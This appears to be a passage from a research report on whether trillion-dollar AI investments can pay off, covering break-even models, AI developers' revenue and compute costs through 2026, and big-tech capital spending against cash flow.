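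Shulman would say that Acemoglu is estimating the value of a different kind of AI. An estimate like Acemoglu's depends on how many existing human tasks AI can take over and how much each saves. Martens points out that this approach largely leaves out tasks beyond human ability and AI that finds new ways to automate work by itself. That may not matter for chatbots and office software, but it matters a great deal for a system that could replace whole professions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a trillion dollars would buy such a system.

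Martens also calculates a break-even point. He supposes that digital companies, which he takes to be a tenth of the economy, invest $1 trillion in AI, and that this raises productivity by 3% in the other nine tenths. Total output then rises by 2.7%. If the investors collected the entire gain, the economy would have to be $37 trillion for them to recover their money. If they collected half, which he considers more realistic, it would have to be a little over $70 trillion, nearly the whole output of the advanced economies. He calls a trillion dollars "a credible choke-point".

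Martens' assumption about value capture is generous, but his calculation is also pessimistic because it sets the entire investment against one year of gains. A productivity improvement normally lasts. If the 2.7% gain lasted five years in economies worth $75 trillion, it would be worth about $10 trillion in total, and investors could recover their trillion by collecting a tenth of it instead of half. With a 60% margin, they would need to collect about a sixth. If they had to spend another trillion every year to keep the gain, the one-year comparison would be the right one.

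Acemoglu and Martens both wrote before AI revenue grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026. But Martens based his concerns about timing on older technologies, and those concerns remain. Companies that adopt a new digital technology must first pay to reorganise their work around it. Research he cites found that measured productivity therefore tends to dip before it rises, in a J shape. He expects AI to spread through the economy much more slowly than developers improve it.

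Later AI systems may shorten the delay in adoption, as people often argue, because one that can work like a remote employee would need less reorganisation than a new software package does. But that doesn't help a developer who has to recover the cost of today's systems. Slow adoption hurts AI investors more than it hurt the builders of railways, because chips lose about half their value in two years under the depreciation rule that Cottier and colleagues used.

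### Who keeps the gains?

Competition can pass most of the gains from AI to its users. If several companies sell similar models, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of running the model, which leaves little to repay the cost of training. Subscription prices give a rough idea of how the gains are split. Martens reports that a professional subscription in 2024 cost less than €60 a month per employee, or about €720 a year. He also cites a study in which AI assistance made call-centre staff 10% more productive. For an employee who costs €50,000 a year, that gain is worth €5,000, so the seller would collect about 14% of it. That is close to the 10% in the worked case, although companies trying to win customers may be charging too little to stay in business.

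A rival might also copy the model within months. As Denain and Wu argued, a follower can reproduce a result for much less than the leader paid to find it. If a developer could charge a premium for only six months, it would earn $180 billion in the worked case instead of $1.8 trillion. But most of a trillion-dollar outlay goes on data centres, and a rival that has copied the model still needs chips to run it for customers. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge for access whichever model they run. Scarcity protects companies that own their hardware better than those that rent it, and it may give chipmakers the largest share of the payoff. In Shulman's scenario, buyers pay ten times as much for factory output, which would send a good part of the payoff to chipmakers.

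Even if nobody copies a model directly, it loses value quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score through a developer's paid interface has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or as much as thirteenfold. They expect AI labour at today's level to become a commodity, with customers switching freely between suppliers. If the price falls fivefold each year while the developer sells the same amount of work at the same percentage margin, five years of sales bring in only 1.25 times the first year's profit, because each year's profit is a fifth of the previous year's. The payoff in the worked case then falls to $450 billion, and even certain success would not justify the outlay.

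Developers can respond by selling more as the price falls and by continuing to release better models that command a higher price. Genewein and colleagues note that some customers will always need the best available system. Cyber-defence is one example, because attackers will be using the best systems too. But developers also have to pay to train each new model. The rule then has to compare continuing revenue with continuing costs, and the "five years of use" must refer to how long the company stays at the frontier rather than how long any one model is used.

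The wage bill may also overstate what AI could earn, because employers pay $60 trillion only because human labour is scarce. Once AI can do a task for a tenth of the wage, nobody will keep paying the old price, and revenue from that task may be only a tenth of the wages it replaced. The worked case already allows for this, because capturing 10% of the value is the same as selling the work at a 90% discount. But it leaves out the fact that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

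How much more work buyers purchase when the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand. If it is 1, total spending stays the same. After a 90% fall in price, spending would be 32% of the old wage bill at an elasticity of 0.5, and more than three times the old wage bill at 1.5. In the worked case, spending falls to 10% of the old wage bill because the amount of work sold doesn't change.

The historical evidence is unclear about which to expect. In a 2021 study that Martens discusses, the economist William Nordhaus looked at telephones, computers and telecommunications, whose prices had fallen rapidly for two decades. He found no conclusive evidence that their share of the economy was rising or falling, which is roughly what an elasticity near 1 would produce. If demand for AI labour were similarly elastic, its sellers could earn far more than in the worked case, though they would also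 need far more chips to supply that labour.

### When does it pay to keep raising the budget?

The rule covers a single outlay, but the cost argument is about a budget that multiplies every year, so revenue has to keep growing to justify each increase. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) combine a scaling law with the textbook model of a profit-maximising monopoly to work out when revenue grows enough.

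The firm chooses the number of weights in its model (n), the amount of training data (d) and the number of tokens it sells (t), where a token is a word or part of a word. The quality of the model is

q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

where a and b measure how efficiently the firm uses weights and data. The formula takes the smaller of the two terms, so a larger model without more data is no better. Measurements put α and β near 0.3. Doubling both the weights and the data therefore takes four times the compute and raises quality by about 23%.

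Customers will pay more per token for a better model, and less if the firm sells more tokens. Hao and Merrill write the price per token as ω·f(q) − δ·t, where q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ are constants. The function f describes how willingness to pay rises with quality, and its shape depends on a parameter, γ.

- If γ is −1, willingness to pay rises in a straight line with quality.
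- If γ is 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number of dollars to the price that customers would pay.
- If γ is above 0, willingness to pay levels off at a ceiling.

The firm's profit is then

revenue − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

where 6nd is the compute for training, 2nt is the compute for serving customers, and E is the amount of compute that a dollar buys.

For a given quality q, the most revenue the firm can earn is proportional to the square of f(q). If γ is 0 and the model's size and quality grow exponentially, f(q) grows only linearly over time, so revenue grows with the square of time and an exponentially growing training bill eventually overtakes it. If γ is above 0, revenue hits a ceiling and the bill overtakes it sooner. Exponentially growing budgets can stay profitable indefinitely only if γ is below 0, which means that customers' willingness to pay must also grow exponentially as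 models improve.

Hao and Merrill prove upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow. They assume that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute and algorithmic efficiency triples. For γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default, the limit is about 4.1-fold a year. They conclude that developers are expanding too fast because training compute, measured in FLOP, grows fivefold a year. But the limit applies to dollars, so it should be compared with the growth in training cost, which Epoch AI puts at 3.5-fold a year, below the limit.

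That correction doesn't make current spending profitable. An upper limit can rule out faster growth without showing that slower growth is profitable, and if γ is 0, no exponentially growing budget stays profitable forever. Hao and Merrill calculate that the current trend breaks even at a γ of about −0.77. Solving their profit equation for a cost that grows 3.5-fold a year gives almost the same answer, about −0.8. At that value, quality rises about 2.2-fold a year and the price customers would pay per token rises by nearly 90%. The trend is therefore affordable if willingness to pay rises almost as fast as quality, and revenue then has to grow 3.5-fold a year as well.

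The result also depends on conditions outside the firm's control, such as the supply of training data. If the firm runs out of data, a larger model brings no benefit, and cheaper chips only reduce the bill. If the amount of data stayed fixed and chips improved 1.37-fold a year, the best training budget would shrink by 27% a year. Developers hope to avoid this by generating data with AI, but Martens found researchers divided over whether models trained on such data get worse.

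If chips stopped improving, the limits would fall to threefold growth a year for γ = 0 and about 4.7-fold for γ = −1. Growing compute fivefold a year would then require spending to grow fivefold a year, which is more than either limit allows. The budget could still grow exponentially if demand were strong and algorithms kept improving, but not fivefold a year.

The assumption of a monopoly probably makes the results too favorable, since competitors would push prices down. Other assumptions make the results less favorable. Hao and Merrill don't allow willingness to pay to rise faster than quality, and they leave out any effect of better models on the speed of research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that the social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially, and that this is a reason to expect investment to keep growing exponentially. Hao and Merrill find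 the claim poorly defined and point out that he has an interest in it. Still, someone who expects an intelligence explosion believes in the very effects their model omits. The model tests whether revenue from ordinary demand can pay for reaching the threshold, but it doesn't estimate the value of crossing it.

### Society, one firm and a race

Whether a trillion dollars is worth spending also depends on whose benefits are counted. For society as a whole, it hardly matters who captures the value, because savings that go to users still count. In the worked case, AI does $6 trillion of work a year and costs $240 billion a year to run. Over five years the benefit is almost $29 trillion, so the outlay breaks even at a 3.5% chance of success. This assumes that the people whose work AI takes over find something equally useful to do. It also leaves out harm, and Shulman made his conclusion conditional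 on avoiding the destruction of humanity or some comparable disaster. Even a small chance of such a disaster could outweigh the benefit.

A single firm needs a 56% chance in the same case because it collects only a tenth of the value. If the chance is between 3.5% and 56%, the project would be good for society (again leaving out harm), but no firm would undertake it for profit alone. This is the usual economic argument for public funding of research.

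Rivalry can lead companies to spend more in total than they can earn back. If five companies each spend $1 trillion to win the same $1.8 trillion of profit, they lose $3.2 trillion between them. Each may still have good reason to invest. Suppose a company earns $150 billion a year from its existing business and expects to lose half of that for five years if its rivals have better AI. Investing $1 trillion avoids that $375 billion loss. If it also gives the company a 40% chance of earning the $1.8 trillion, the total expected benefit is almost $1.1 trillion, which is more than the investment costs. Without the threat to its existing business, the company would lose $280 billion on average by making the same investment.

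Martens compares AI spending to a game of chicken in which no large technology company is willing to cut first. He observes that investors mark down the shares of companies that show signs of slowing, even when profits are under pressure. A firm in this position may keep spending well after the industry as a whole can no longer recover its money. Fear of rivals can therefore delay a stall, but it also increases the losses if the revenue doesn't come.

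Governments may spend a trillion dollars on AI mainly for military advantage, not profit. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will become the United States' most important national defence project, and Martens describes an AI arms race with China that neither country feels able to leave, whatever it costs. A government that sees AI this way could go ahead with the project even if none of the inputs in the investment rule were favourable.

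## Do AI revenues support that case so far?

The payoff argument depends on sales of each generation of models helping to pay for the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have now sold models for long enough to test this. The evidence improved in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so most of its figures still come from executives, investors and the press.

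### Sales since 2023

OpenAI reportedly earned only $28 million in 2022, according to *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter by You and Bye (2026). ChatGPT and GPT-4 lifted its revenue run rate to $1 billion during 2023. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, then more than quadrupled to $30 billion in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold to $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year.

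This growth also beat the companies' own expectations. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated recent trends and found that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by the middle of the year. Epoch called this method aggressive, because growth usually slows as companies get bigger and both companies reportedly expected theirs to slow. Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's by the second quarter.

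| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2023 | $1 billion run rate | – | Estimate by You and Bye |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion run rate | $1 billion run rate | Reports collected by Epoch AI |
| Full year 2025 | $13 billion revenue | $4.59 billion revenue | OpenAI: press report. Anthropic: annual accounts |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | $4.7 billion revenue | Anthropic's quarterly accounts |
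| Second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion revenue | $11.6 billion revenue | OpenAI: worked back from the third quarter. Anthropic: quarterly accounts |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion revenue | $17 billion revenue | OpenAI: press reports of an investor presentation. Anthropic: quarterly accounts |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion run rate | – | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
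| End of November 2026 | $50 billion run rate | – | Unnamed people familiar with the company |

The most reliable number in the table is Anthropic's revenue for 2025, because a company that lists in the United States must have its annual accounts audited, while quarterly accounts usually get a lighter check. The number comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which also gives growth of 1,089% over the previous year, so revenue in 2024 was about $390 million. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters of 2026. OpenAI's third-quarter figures are less certain because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes them from press reports of a presentation that the public hasn't seen.

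Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud platforms differently. When a customer buys Claude through a platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the platform's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from such sales. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. It doesn't affect either company's profit.

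Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow about 4.6-fold a year, faster than the 3.5-fold growth in training costs. But most of the third-quarter increase may have come early in the quarter. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and the quarter's revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

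OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter and then stalled. Its run rate was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the company largely blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to its models having lost ground to OpenAI's. He expects growth to pick up again. If both explanations are right, customers move quickly to whichever company has the better model, and a developer that stops improving its models could lose sales within months.

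Price cuts also slowed growth a little. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%. So far the volume of work has risen much faster than prices have fallen, as the payoff argument requires. But this doesn't measure the elasticity of demand, because the models were also improving and new customers were arriving.

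### Revenue against the compute bill

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster year over year than its spending on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier and compute costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). In the third quarter, revenue was up 1,127% and compute costs were up 382%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

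The quarterly figures are less favourable. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, compared with $0.40 at the start of 2025. Combining that ratio with the company's published totals gives the following estimates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
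| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's compute bill grew by about 77% in the third quarter, much faster than its revenue. About $5 billion of the bill paid for capacity hired at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under the company's long contracts. Anthropic expects cheaper capacity to replace it. One quarter is too short to show a trend, and part of the extra cost was for getting capacity quickly. Still, the third quarter is a reason not to read too much into the second, when sales soared on capacity that Anthropic had mostly ordered 12 to 18 months earlier.

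OpenAI's position is weaker. Its annualized revenue tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, but its compute spending is also growing about threefold a year. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It therefore spent about $2.10 for each dollar it earned, down from $2.60 in 2025, but its loss in dollars is still growing. To break even, OpenAI would have to roughly double its sales without raising its costs.

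Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, though far worse than OpenAI's results, is a poor measure of how its business is doing. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $1.26 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

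### Profit on each model, losses each year

Anthropic's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 85% in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. This figure doesn't subtract the cloud platforms' commissions, which Anthropic counts under sales and marketing. Subtracting that whole category leaves 66% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. The 60% margin assumed in the trillion-dollar example above is therefore realistic for Anthropic, at least for now. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, which helps keep prices and margins up. The company warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

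Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models, so a company with a gross margin of 66% can still make an operating loss. The timing of that cost matters as much as its size. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion developing model A in the first year and sells it in the second. Each new model costs three times as much to develop as the last and brings in four times its own development cost during one year on sale. Half of that revenue goes to serving customers.

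| Year | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Development of the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | $1 billion (A) | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion (A) | $2 billion | $3 billion (B) | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion (B) | $6 billion | $9 billion (C) | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $36 billion (C) | $18 billion | $27 billion (D) | −$9 billion |

Model A earns $1 billion more than it cost to develop and serve, B earns $3 billion more and C earns $9 billion more. Yet the company loses money every year, and the losses grow. Over the four years, the three models make a total profit of $13 billion, but the company loses $14 billion because it has also spent $27 billion on model D, which it hasn't begun to sell.

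If the company kept its budget flat in year 4, spending $9 billion on D as it had on C, its $9 billion loss would become a $9 billion profit. It could make the same profit in year 5 if D sold as well as C had. But customers might not pay as much for D if rivals had kept raising their budgets. If D brought in $18 billion, half of C's revenue, the profit would disappear. A developer that stops increasing its spending becomes profitable at once, but whether it stays profitable depends on what its competitors do.

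A model that sells badly does more damage. If C brought in only $12 billion, the same as B, and the company had already committed $27 billion to D, the loss in year 4 would be $21 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. Developers have to order it long before they know how well the next model will sell. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that many of Anthropic's contracts also oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Some contracts are easier to leave, such as the one with SpaceX, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from 2027.

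Anthropic's accounts fit the pattern of the example. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which relies on press reports, puts the company's spending on training models in 2025 at $4.1 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving customers and paying for sales and marketing, more than twice what it spent on training in 2025. The comparison is rough because some models on sale in 2026 also drew on research done that year. But it suggests that Anthropic earned back a year's spending on training within six months.

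The growth of the research budget also explains the small operating loss in that half-year. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. If research spending had stayed at the earlier level and customers had bought just as much, the $693 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $4 billion. Customers would probably have bought less, though, because the extra research helped produce the models they were buying. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, because the published figures don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research.

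### How much revenue does the build-out need?

A company can cover its own research costs even if the industry builds more data centres than customers will ever pay for. To estimate the revenue the build-out needs, suppose the largest technology companies hold their capital expenditure at $725 billion a year, slightly above the nearly $700 billion that Axios gives for 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, each year's purchases add $145 billion to annual depreciation. After five years, depreciation reaches $725 billion a year and stays there.

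Companies that sell AI also have to pay for staff, marketing and other expenses. If compute takes half of their revenue, they need sales of $1.45 trillion a year. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, and at that share the companies would need sales of $1.25 trillion a year.

Annual sales across the whole generative AI market are close to $200 billion, according to an estimate by the research group Exponential View that You and Bye cite. They would have to grow about sevenfold to reach $1.45 trillion. If companies put each year's equipment into service the year after they buy it, sales must grow by about 49% a year from 2026 to reach that level by 2031. That is far slower than OpenAI and Anthropic have grown, but much faster than the 20% to 30% a year that You and Bye give for mature technology giants. At 30% a year, sales in 2031 would be only about half the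 required amount.

Some of this spending is on equipment for ordinary cloud computing. The same companies also use AI to choose advertisements and rank search results, which brings in revenue that the $200 billion doesn't include. If a third of the spending serves purposes other than selling AI models, the required sales fall to about $970 billion.

But depreciation doesn't include electricity, maintenance or a return for investors. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, five years of spending would pay for about 95 gigawatts, which would cost $810 billion a year to own and run. The required sales would then be about $1.6 trillion.

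The amount also depends on spending staying flat. If capital expenditure grew by 50% a year until 2030, yearly depreciation would reach $1.9 trillion in 2031 and the required sales would be $3.8 trillion. Revenue would have to grow by 80% a year for five years to keep up. So revenue growth can justify the present level of investment if it continues at even half its recent pace for several years, but each further increase in investment requires faster growth or more years of it.

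In his 2024 essay *AI's $600 billion question*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked whether AI could ever earn enough to justify its infrastructure. A year later, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he called that figure "quaint". By then companies were discussing data centres totalling 100 or even 250 gigawatts, and he argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, would justify them. At Epoch AI's prices, and if compute spending is half of revenue, 100 gigawatts would need sales of $1.7 trillion a year and 250 gigawatts more than $4 trillion.

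Whether such sales require AGI depends mostly on how much of the value of AI's work sellers collect. If they collect 10%, sales of $1.45 trillion a year mean that AI does work worth $14.5 trillion, almost a quarter of the world's wage bill. In that case, Cahn's conclusion seems about right. If they collect 30%, the work is worth $4.8 trillion, or 8% of the wage bill, which very good software might achieve without replacing whole professions.

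Cahn also doubted that AGI was close, partly because GPT-5 had improved only modestly on earlier models. At the time, ChatGPT's annualized revenue was about $12 billion and Anthropic's was $5 billion. Revenue has since risen far more than his diagnosis would suggest, so his timing looks wrong. His arithmetic still matters because investment plans have grown along with revenue.

Anthropic faces the same problem on a smaller scale. By early November it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. If compute took half of its revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $140 billion in those twelve months, which would require sales to grow by about 31% a quarter. They grew by 47% in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that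 the company will eventually need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

OpenAI has contracts for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year. If compute took half of its revenue, OpenAI would need revenue averaging about $375 billion a year, seven and a half times its run rate in November.

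### What are customers paying for?

Revenue on this scale will last only if customers get more out of AI than they pay for it. Their increased buying is the best sign that they do. Anthropic reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already buying a year ago now spend about nine times as much. According to Financial Express, the number of customers who paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, and around 250 paid at least $10 million.

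A company that multiplies its spending on a product by nine usually finds the product useful, but it may spend that much before it knows whether the product is worth the price, particularly if its managers fear falling behind competitors. Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion each over nine months. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic hasn't named them, and that many of its customers could cut their spending at any time. If some of the five build products on top of Claude, Anthropic's revenue from them depends on whether those products benefit their own customers.

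For most consumers, the gain doesn't appear in revenue. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5% of its weekly users, and more than a billion people use it without paying. If free use were worth $5 a month to each of them, their consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) would total about $65 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire run rate. OpenAI can collect some of this value through advertising, which has reached a run rate of $3 billion, or less than $3 a year for each person who doesn't pay.

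Revenue growth in 2026 comes mainly from software. You and Bye think that coding agents, systems that can write and test programs with little supervision, crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Customers now use Claude for office work as well as programming. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the units of text and code that its models read and write, rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay this way have larger bills when they give the models more work.

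A larger AI bill doesn't show that an employer has replaced anyone. The employer may be paying for AI with money it used to spend on wages, or paying for it on top of wages because its programmers get more done. Both look the same in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic itself is an example of the second. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, yet the number of employees had grown by about 170% in a year. This is weak evidence about other employers, because a company whose revenue grows twelvefold might have hired even more people without AI. But it does show that AI can write most of a company's code while the company still wants many more staff.

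AI revenue is also small relative to wages, which counts against widespread replacement. The $200 billion generative AI market is about 0.3% of a $60 trillion wage bill. Even if sellers collected only a tenth of the value of AI's work, that work would be worth about $2 trillion a year, or 3% of the wage bill. Current sales therefore mainly show strong demand for coding and office tools. They support the claim in the payoff argument that better models can quickly bring in much more money, but they don't yet show that AI can do whole jobs across the economy.

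How much further revenue can grow depends on whether the growth comes from progress in AI or from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to new customers. You and Bye suggest that growth so far may be a series of S-curves, in which a new ability sets off a burst of sales that later levels off. ChatGPT started one and coding agents another. If AI learns to manage large projects or do most office work, another burst could follow. Without further progress, they expect diffusion to keep revenue rising for a while and then slow down.

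OpenAI's flat sales in October and November are only weak evidence that growth depends on new abilities. Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic, in which case the market as a whole kept growing.

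## Who can pay before the revenue arrives?

AI companies have to buy chips and buildings long before those assets earn anything, so a project that would make a profit can still fail because the cash runs out first. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, takes two years to build, and then earns $13 billion a year above its running costs for five years. It would earn $65 billion in total, a profit of $27 billion before interest. But if lenders lose confidence and stop lending after the owner has spent $25 billion, the owner can't raise the last $13 billion and is left with an unfinished data centre that earns nothing.

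Companies that rent out AI chips routinely have to pay for capacity before it brings in revenue. A sponsored article in The Information, a technology news site, calls capital the real bottleneck in AI. In the article, Charles Fisher, the finance chief of the chip-rental company Lambda, described it as more of a "choreography problem", because customers want capacity quickly and data centres can take years to build. Lambda's competitor Nebius looks for sites, customers and lenders at the same time. It can borrow more easily because Meta has promised to buy any capacity that Nebius can't sell.

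### The cloud companies' own cash

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of *operating cash flow*, the cash a business has left from customers' payments after covering its running costs. What remains after capital expenditure is *free cash flow*, which a company can save or pay out to its shareholders.

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Their guidance for 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also counts SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, puts the figure at up to $828 billion. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according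 to The Next Web (2026).

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a total. Meta has postponed its guidance. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle has grown more slowly than their capital expenditure. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the companies' quarterly accounts since the release of GPT-4. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved that estimate to anywhere between the second and fourth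 quarters.

In the third quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion on capital projects and took in $199 billion from operations, according to Binance Research figures reported in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. The research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange isn't an obvious authority on cloud companies' accounts, but its figures are consistent with those for the first nine months of the year. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, puts capital expenditure for that period at $556.9 billion and operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Capital expenditure had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), quarterly capital expenditure had already overtaken operating cash flow in the second quarter.

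The next table compares Epoch AI's trend for each company with its free cash flow in the third quarter. Most of the cash-flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Oracle's figure is the five-company total minus the other four companies' figures.

| Company | When its trend lines cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
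|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | About −$6 billion |
| Amazon | Around June 2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year ahead of its trend. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters ahead of trend. A European fine and an inventory of chip systems for sale made Alphabet's third quarter look worse.

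These companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over its working life. All five remain very profitable, and Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities. The five have also nearly stopped buying back their own shares, which saved them $68 billion in nine months compared with a year earlier. They can't save that much again, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks is left to cut.

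The gap is small for now. The five companies could have paid for about 87% of their capital expenditure in the September quarter from their own operations. But if capital expenditure and operating cash flow both stayed on trend, the gap would grow from about $31 billion a quarter to $146 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $364 billion a year later, when outsiders would be paying for more than half of the build-out. Epoch AI warns that its trends are simple extrapolations, and AI sales may well make cash flow grow faster, since Google's cloud revenue has doubled in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

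### Shareholders and bondholders

Selling new shares is the safest way for a company to raise money, because it never has to repay the buyers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026, alongside a $10 billion private sale to Berkshire Hathaway. The $84.75 billion is only about 2.4% of what Alphabet was worth at the end of October. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November.

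How much a company can raise this way depends on its share price, which can change in a day. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one session after it published its third-quarter results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the loss at about $500 billion, nearly six times the amount of the planned sale. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, even though its revenue beat forecasts. Shares in Microsoft, the only one of the five with cash to spare, barely moved after its results. Phillips (2026) concludes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom now depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets".

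Issuing bonds doesn't dilute shareholders, but the company has to repay the debt even if its AI business fails. The five companies issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. From 2015 to 2024, the big technology companies investing in AI issued an average of $32 billion of such bonds a year, according to Servaas Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025). Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar issue since 2017.

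Some obligations don't appear as debt. According to a Moody's report cited by Axios, the largest technology companies have more than half a trillion dollars in off-balance-sheet data centre leases. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than five years of operating cash flow at its third-quarter rate. A company with such contracts can't stop spending immediately if its shareholders object.

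### OpenAI's bill to 2030

OpenAI has neither a profitable older business nor a credit rating from the major agencies. Unnamed people who know the company's finances say it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

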